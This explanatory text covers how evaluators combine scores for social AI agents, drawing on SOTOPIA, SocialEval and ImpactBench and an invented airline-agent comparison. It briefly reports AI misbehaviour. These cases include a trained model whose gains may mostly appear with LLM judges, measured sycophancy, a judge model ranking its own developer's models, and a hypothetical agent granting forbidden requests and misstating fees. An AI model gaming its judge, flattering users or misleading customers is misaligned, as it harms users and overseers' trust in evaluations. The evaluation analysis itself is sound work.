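An evaluator who has measured task success, trust calibration, satisfaction, conflict resolution and conversational norms has a dozen numbers for each agent, and someone still has to choose an agent. She can report the numbers in three ways. A weighted total multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. A threshold rule rejects every agent below a minimum task success score, then compares the rest on their social scores. A profile lists the scores side by side without a total.

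The weights in a total are exchange rates. In

$$\text{total} = \sum_i w_i s_i$$

s_i is the agent's score on measure i and w_i is that measure's weight. A gain of one point on measure i makes up for a loss of w_i/w_j points on measure j. If task success and satisfaction both run from 0 to 100, and success has twice the weight, the company would give up a point of success for anything more than two points of satisfaction.

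A total suits decisions that need a single number, such as training an agent or screening hundreds of versions automatically, as long as the company would accept the trade-offs between scores that the total implies. A threshold suits a decision to launch, because good social scores can't make up for an agent that fails too often. But an agent just below the minimum loses to one just above it, however much better its social scores are, and task success beyond the minimum gets no credit. A profile suits public reports, whose readers want different things, and developers who need to know what to fix. But it shows which agent is best overall only when one is at least as good as the others on every score, and readers who already have a favourite can usually find a score to support it.

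### SOTOPIA's seven scores

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is the main example of a social intelligence test that reports a total score. Language models play characters who each have a private goal, a personality, an occupation and a secret. The characters take turns to speak, gesture or act until one of them leaves or they reach 20 turns. In one scenario, an antique chair is on sale for $100, and the buyer's goal is to get it for $80 while the seller's is to get $90. Each of the 90 scenarios has five pairs of characters, which makes 450 tasks.

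GPT-4 then scored each character on seven dimensions. Crowdworkers rated 200 episodes on the same scales to validate GPT-4's scores. The last column shows the correlation between GPT-4's scores and the workers' average when models played the characters.

| Dimension | Range | What it scores | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 to 10 | Whether the character achieved its goal | 0.71 |
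| Relationship | −5 to 5 | Whether the relationship got better or worse | 0.56 |
| Material benefit | −5 to 5 | Money and other economic gains or losses | 0.62 |
| Social rules | −10 to 0 | Breaches of norms or laws | 0.33 |
| Believability | 0 to 10 | Whether the behaviour was natural and in character | 0.45 |
| Secrets | −10 to 0 | Whether the character gave away private information | 0.22 |
| Knowledge | 0 to 10 | Whether it learned something new and important | 0.33 |

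The workers agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.50). When people played the characters, the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and human ratings rose to 0.78 for goals but fell to 0.34 for material benefit and 0.27 for believability. GPT-4 was therefore a fair substitute for human raters on goals but a poor one on secrets. Later papers commonly report the plain average of the seven scores as overall social intelligence, which weights them all equally even though some are less trustworthy than others.

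### What the average hides

These invented scores show how much two agents with the same average can differ.

| | Goal | Relationship | Material benefit | Social rules | Believability | Secrets | Knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt agent | 9 | −2 | 5 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 3.57 |
| Friendly agent | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3.57 |

The blunt agent almost fully achieved its goal but broke a social rule and damaged the relationship. The friendly agent achieved less but improved the relationship. *ALSO* (2026), a method for improving agents' strategies, rescales every dimension to between 0 and 1 before averaging, but each original range is ten points wide, so the two agents would still tie at 0.79. Doubling the weight of the goal puts the blunt agent ahead, 4.25 to 3.88, and doubling the weight of the relationship instead puts the friendly agent ahead, 3.63 to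 2.88.

Equal weights also don't give the dimensions equal influence, because a score on which agents hardly differ has little effect on their ranking. In the original results, the average was 3.31 for GPT-4 and 1.87 for MPT-30b, the weakest of the four models. Goals and believability account for about two-thirds of that gap, while social rules and secrets account for almost none, since all four models scored between −0.14 and −0.07 on both. If an otherwise faultless agent committed a violation that earned −10 for social rules in one episode out of 100, its overall average would fall by only 0.014.

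Some evidence does support the average. In *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten models played 22 social games, such as bargaining and finding a hidden spy, in which the rules determine the winner. An LLM judge scored the transcripts with SOTOPIA's rubric. Its scores agreed with the outcome in 92.5% of comparisons between two players, and its ranking of the models was almost identical to their ranking by results (Spearman 0.98). This is weaker evidence about conversations without a winner, because a judge can often tell from a game's transcript who won. The overall ranking also hid large differences between games. Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest model overall, came first in three.

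Some recent papers use the average more cautiously. *Agentic Social Strategy Discovery* (2026) treats the goal score as its main result and the average as a secondary summary. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports the average alongside the separate scores.

### SOTOPIA as a training target

Training an agent usually requires a single number, and researchers soon used SOTOPIA's scores for this purpose. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly for goal completion. On the hardest tasks, GPT-4 gave the trained model 5.71 out of 10 for goal completion and itself 5.89. Human raters gave the trained model 4.29 and GPT-4 5.25, a gap of 0.96 points compared with 0.18 in GPT-4's ratings. The training didn't harm the relationship between the speakers, which human raters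 scored 1.91 points higher for the trained model than for the original.

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) tried a composite reward that averaged the goal, relationship and knowledge scores. The table shows the resulting goal scores on the hard tasks.

| Training method | Goal score from GPT-4o | Goal score from people |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Reward for goals only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
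| Reward for goals, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Adding the two social dimensions raised the LLM judge's score by 0.60 and human raters' score by 0.09. Yu and colleagues argue that the model did not simply learn to score well with its judge, because the improvement held with five different LLM judges and with people. But the improvement with people was less than a sixth as large, so most of the gain may appear only with LLM judges.

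Rewarding only the relationship produced a goal score of 7.24, as good as rewarding only goals. This suggests that the parts of a composite reward conflict little in SOTOPIA, where most scenarios are basically cooperative. An airline agent that has to refuse a waiver faces more conflict, because the customer would be happier if the agent broke the policy.

Which training method appears better can also depend on whether a paper reports the goal score or the average. In *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (Wang, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a method called EPO scored higher than Sotopia-RL on goals (8.41 versus 8.31) but lower on the average (3.86 versus 3.90), though both differences are small.

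Scores left out of the training reward provide an independent check on the agent. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) reports yes-or-no outcomes alongside SOTOPIA's ratings. It also reports three diagnostic scores that are not part of the training reward, including one for whether the agent distinguishes stated facts from assumptions.

### Scoring goals and abilities separately

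*SocialEval* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports two results instead of a total. The first comes from 153 branching stories, which screenwriters wrote in Chinese and the team translated into English. The model plays the main character and chooses what to say at each branch, and the ending shows whether the character achieved the goal. The second comes from a separate test of 2,493 multiple-choice questions, in which the model has to pick the line that shows a particular interpersonal ability, such as persuasion.

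| | Best model, Chinese | People, Chinese | Best model, English | People, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goals achieved | 47% | 62% | 46% | 55% |
| Ability questions answered correctly | 78% | 80% | 75% | 79% |

The best models were close to people at recognising social skills but well behind them at using those skills to reach a goal. Averaging the two results would have hidden this difference. The models also tended to choose friendly and constructive lines even when these led to failure, while people adapted more. The 19 models date from early 2025 or before, and the human figures come from only 20 graduate students, so the size of the gap is weak evidence of how current agents compare with people.

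Models can also rank differently on the two results. On the Chinese version, Qwen-2.5-72B achieved more goals than Llama-3.3-70B (40% vs. 38%) but answered fewer ability questions correctly (70% vs. 72%).

Even a separate goal score needs interpretation, because in 20 of the stories the character's goal harms someone else. DeepSeek-R1 achieved these harmful goals 28% of the time in Chinese, compared with 51% for people. A company might prefer a model that fails at them, so results on these stories shouldn't count towards a total in which higher is always better.

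### ImpactBench and the choice of weights

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026), released in October, shows how combining hundreds of scores affects a ranking. It turns 26 benchmarks into 809 metrics, each a yes-or-no question about an assistant's behaviour. Of these, 460 check for desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, and 349 check for harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery. Claude Sonnet 5 played teenage and adult users in conversations of up to six turns with ten models, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged the resulting 48,540 transcripts.

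The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They differed much more in avoiding the harmful behaviour (29.8% to 68.4%) than in showing the desirable one (59.2% to 75.1%). These results come from stress tests, so they don't show how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated the harm-avoidance rate twice, once with equal weight for each conversation and once with equal weight for each benchmark. The table shows the top five models.

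| Model | Conversations weighted equally | Benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.8% (5th) | 55.9% (5th) |

Neither set of weights is neutral. Two large benchmarks supply more than half of the result when conversations count equally, and a benchmark with a single harm metric counts as much as one with 109 when benchmarks count equally. Terra leads under both sets of weights, but the next three models are within a point of one another in the last column, so a careful report would call them tied.

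A different judge might also change the order. Luna, which judged the transcripts, was itself one of the ten models, and the two OpenAI models took the top two places. This doesn't prove that Luna favoured them, but a second judge from another developer would make the ranking more convincing.

Nineteen outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and their majority verdict matched Luna's in 83.3% of cases (kappa 0.667). That figure appears to be based on four metrics, the only ones for which several experts rated the same conversations. On those four, the experts' agreement with one another ranged from poor to moderate (Krippendorff's alpha 0.12 to 0.54). The result is encouraging for those metrics but provides little evidence about the other 805.

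Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend reading the results as a profile, and their data support this. GLM-5.2 came ninth out of ten for desirable behaviour overall but first on a benchmark of support for creative work. For the public, they publish an "AI Nutrition Label" with letter grades. Luna gets a B− overall and Sonnet 5 a C+, although their underlying scores are close, at 0.71 and 0.69. The separate grades are more useful. Sonnet does better than Luna at avoiding sycophancy but worse at avoiding toxicity, and the two get a D− and an F for promoting learning, which a teacher couldn't tell from the overall grades.

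### A worked report for two versions of the airline's agent

Suppose the airline has to choose between version A, its current agent, and version B, a friendlier one. All the figures here are invented. Recruits had 600 conversations with each version, asking for something the policy allows in 400 of them and something it forbids in the other 200. Other recruits received 300 correct and 100 incorrect pieces of advice from each version. The satisfaction and complaint figures come from a trial with 5,000 real customers per version. "Came back" means that the customer reopened the case, complained or disputed a charge within 60 days. A grave breach is a false statement that could cost the customer money.

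| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Task success (95% interval) | 86% (83–89%) | 80% (77–83%) |
| Success on allowed requests | 84% | 87% |
| Success on forbidden requests | 90% | 66% |
| People who followed correct advice | 82% | 93% |
| People who followed incorrect advice | 40% | 65% |
| Satisfaction out of 5 (response rate) | 4.00 (8%) | 4.40 (12%) |
| Satisfaction, adjusted for silent customers | 3.72 | 3.87 |
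| Refused customers who came back | 17% | 11% |
| All customers with forbidden requests who came back | 18% | 16% |
| Minor norm breaches per 100 turns | 4 | 2 |
| Conversations with a minor breach | 25% | 20% |
| Conversations with a grave breach | 1% | 4% |

Several rows mean something different when read together. For example, people relied more on B than on A, but they were worse at telling B's good advice from its bad. The difference between how often they followed correct advice and how often they followed incorrect advice was 42 percentage points for A and 28 for B.

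B's lead in settling disputes is only 2 points, which could easily be due to chance, when the report includes customers whose forbidden requests B wrongly granted. B grants a third of such requests, and many of those customers come back when the airline corrects the mistake. If the report counts only refused customers, B also seems much better at settling disputes.

B commits half as many minor breaches per turn, but its conversations average 12 turns, compared with 8, so the share of customers who experience a minor breach is only a fifth lower.

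The adjusted satisfaction scores come from contacting 300 customers per version who had left no rating. Half of them replied, and their ratings averaged 3.7 for A and 3.8 for B. Weighting these ratings by the share of customers who had originally left none cuts B's lead from 0.40 to 0.15, with a margin of error of about 0.24. The customers who did not reply may differ in satisfaction from both those who did and those who left a rating originally.

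### How the rule decides the winner

The airline could apply any of these rules. The totals use satisfaction scores rescaled so that 1 out of 5 becomes 0 and 5 out of 5 becomes 100.

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Half task success, half unadjusted satisfaction | B, by 82.5 to 80.5 |
| Half task success, half adjusted satisfaction | A, by 77.0 to 75.9 |
| At least 75% task success, then higher satisfaction | B |
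| The same, with grave breaches in at most 2% of conversations | A |
| Profile | Depends on the reader |

The two totals use the same weights and disagree only because of the missing ratings. Both leads are smaller than their margins of error, which are about 3 and 4 points, so neither total is a sound basis for the airline's choice.

Instead of defending one set of weights, the evaluator can report the weight at which the choice changes. If d is the difference between the versions on each measure, the break-even weight for task success is

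$$w^* = \frac{d_{\text{satisfaction}}}{d_{\text{satisfaction}} + d_{\text{success}}}$$

With unadjusted satisfaction, the break-even weight for task success is 10/(10 + 6), or 0.63, so A scores higher only if task success gets more than 63% of the weight. With adjusted satisfaction, the break-even weight falls to 0.38. A manager who thinks task success should get three-quarters of the weight would choose A in either case.

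Task success also depends on how much weight each kind of request gets. A third of the test conversations involved a forbidden request. If only a tenth of real requests are forbidden, A's expected success is 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 90%, or 84.6%, and B's is 84.9%. A's lead of 6 points would disappear without any change in either agent. The report should therefore give success separately for the two kinds of request and state how common each is in real traffic.

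The threshold rules are easier to explain to a manager, but they depend just as much on judgement. If the minimum were 80% instead of 75%, B's estimate would clear it, but part of B's interval would fall below it. The airline therefore also has to decide in advance whether the whole interval must clear the minimum or only the estimate.

The profile doesn't settle whether A or B is better, but it shows the airline a better option than either. B does at least as well as A on allowed requests and is weak mainly on requests it should refuse. The developers could keep B's manner, add a program that blocks changes the policy forbids, and correct B's false statements about fees. They would then have to repeat the whole test, because an agent that refuses more often will probably satisfy fewer customers. For this decision, the best rule is to set a minimum for task success and a maximum for grave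 breaches, then look at the full profile of any version that meets both.

### What the report must disclose

Readers can't interpret any of these figures without knowing how the evaluator obtained them. The examples in the table continue the invented report.

| Item | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partners | Who talked to the agent, and how the evaluator assigned them. For simulated users, the model, version and instructions | 2,000 recruits with one conversation each, assigned at random, with their ages, countries and dialects |
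| Judge | The model and version, what it could see, and whether it shares a developer with any agent | The judge saw the policy and tool records, and its developer made neither version |
| Rubric | The exact questions, with examples, and which breaches count as grave | A false statement about a fee is grave, and a rambling reply is minor |
| Agreement | Between people, and between people and the judge, for each measure separately | Kappa of 0.81 for grave breaches and 0.58 for minor ones, on 200 conversations |
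| Missing data | Response rates, abandoned conversations and exclusions, for each version | 8% and 12% of customers left a rating, and half of those contacted later replied |
| Weights | The weights or thresholds, when the company chose them, and the break-even point | Chosen before the test, and A wins if success has more than 63% of the weight |

ImpactBench meets most of these requirements. It names the simulator and the judge, reports agreement, and gives results under both sets of weights. But its intervals cover only the choice of metrics, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that rerunning the simulated users or the judge would add uncertainty. An evaluator who has the resources should therefore repeat part of the test and report how much the scores change.

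It matters when the airline chose its weights, because anyone who has seen the results can pick weights that favour either version. If the airline changes the rule afterwards for a good reason, such as discovering the grave breaches, the report should give the choice of version under both the old and new rules. It should also say when the airline last checked its cheaper scores against verified outcomes.
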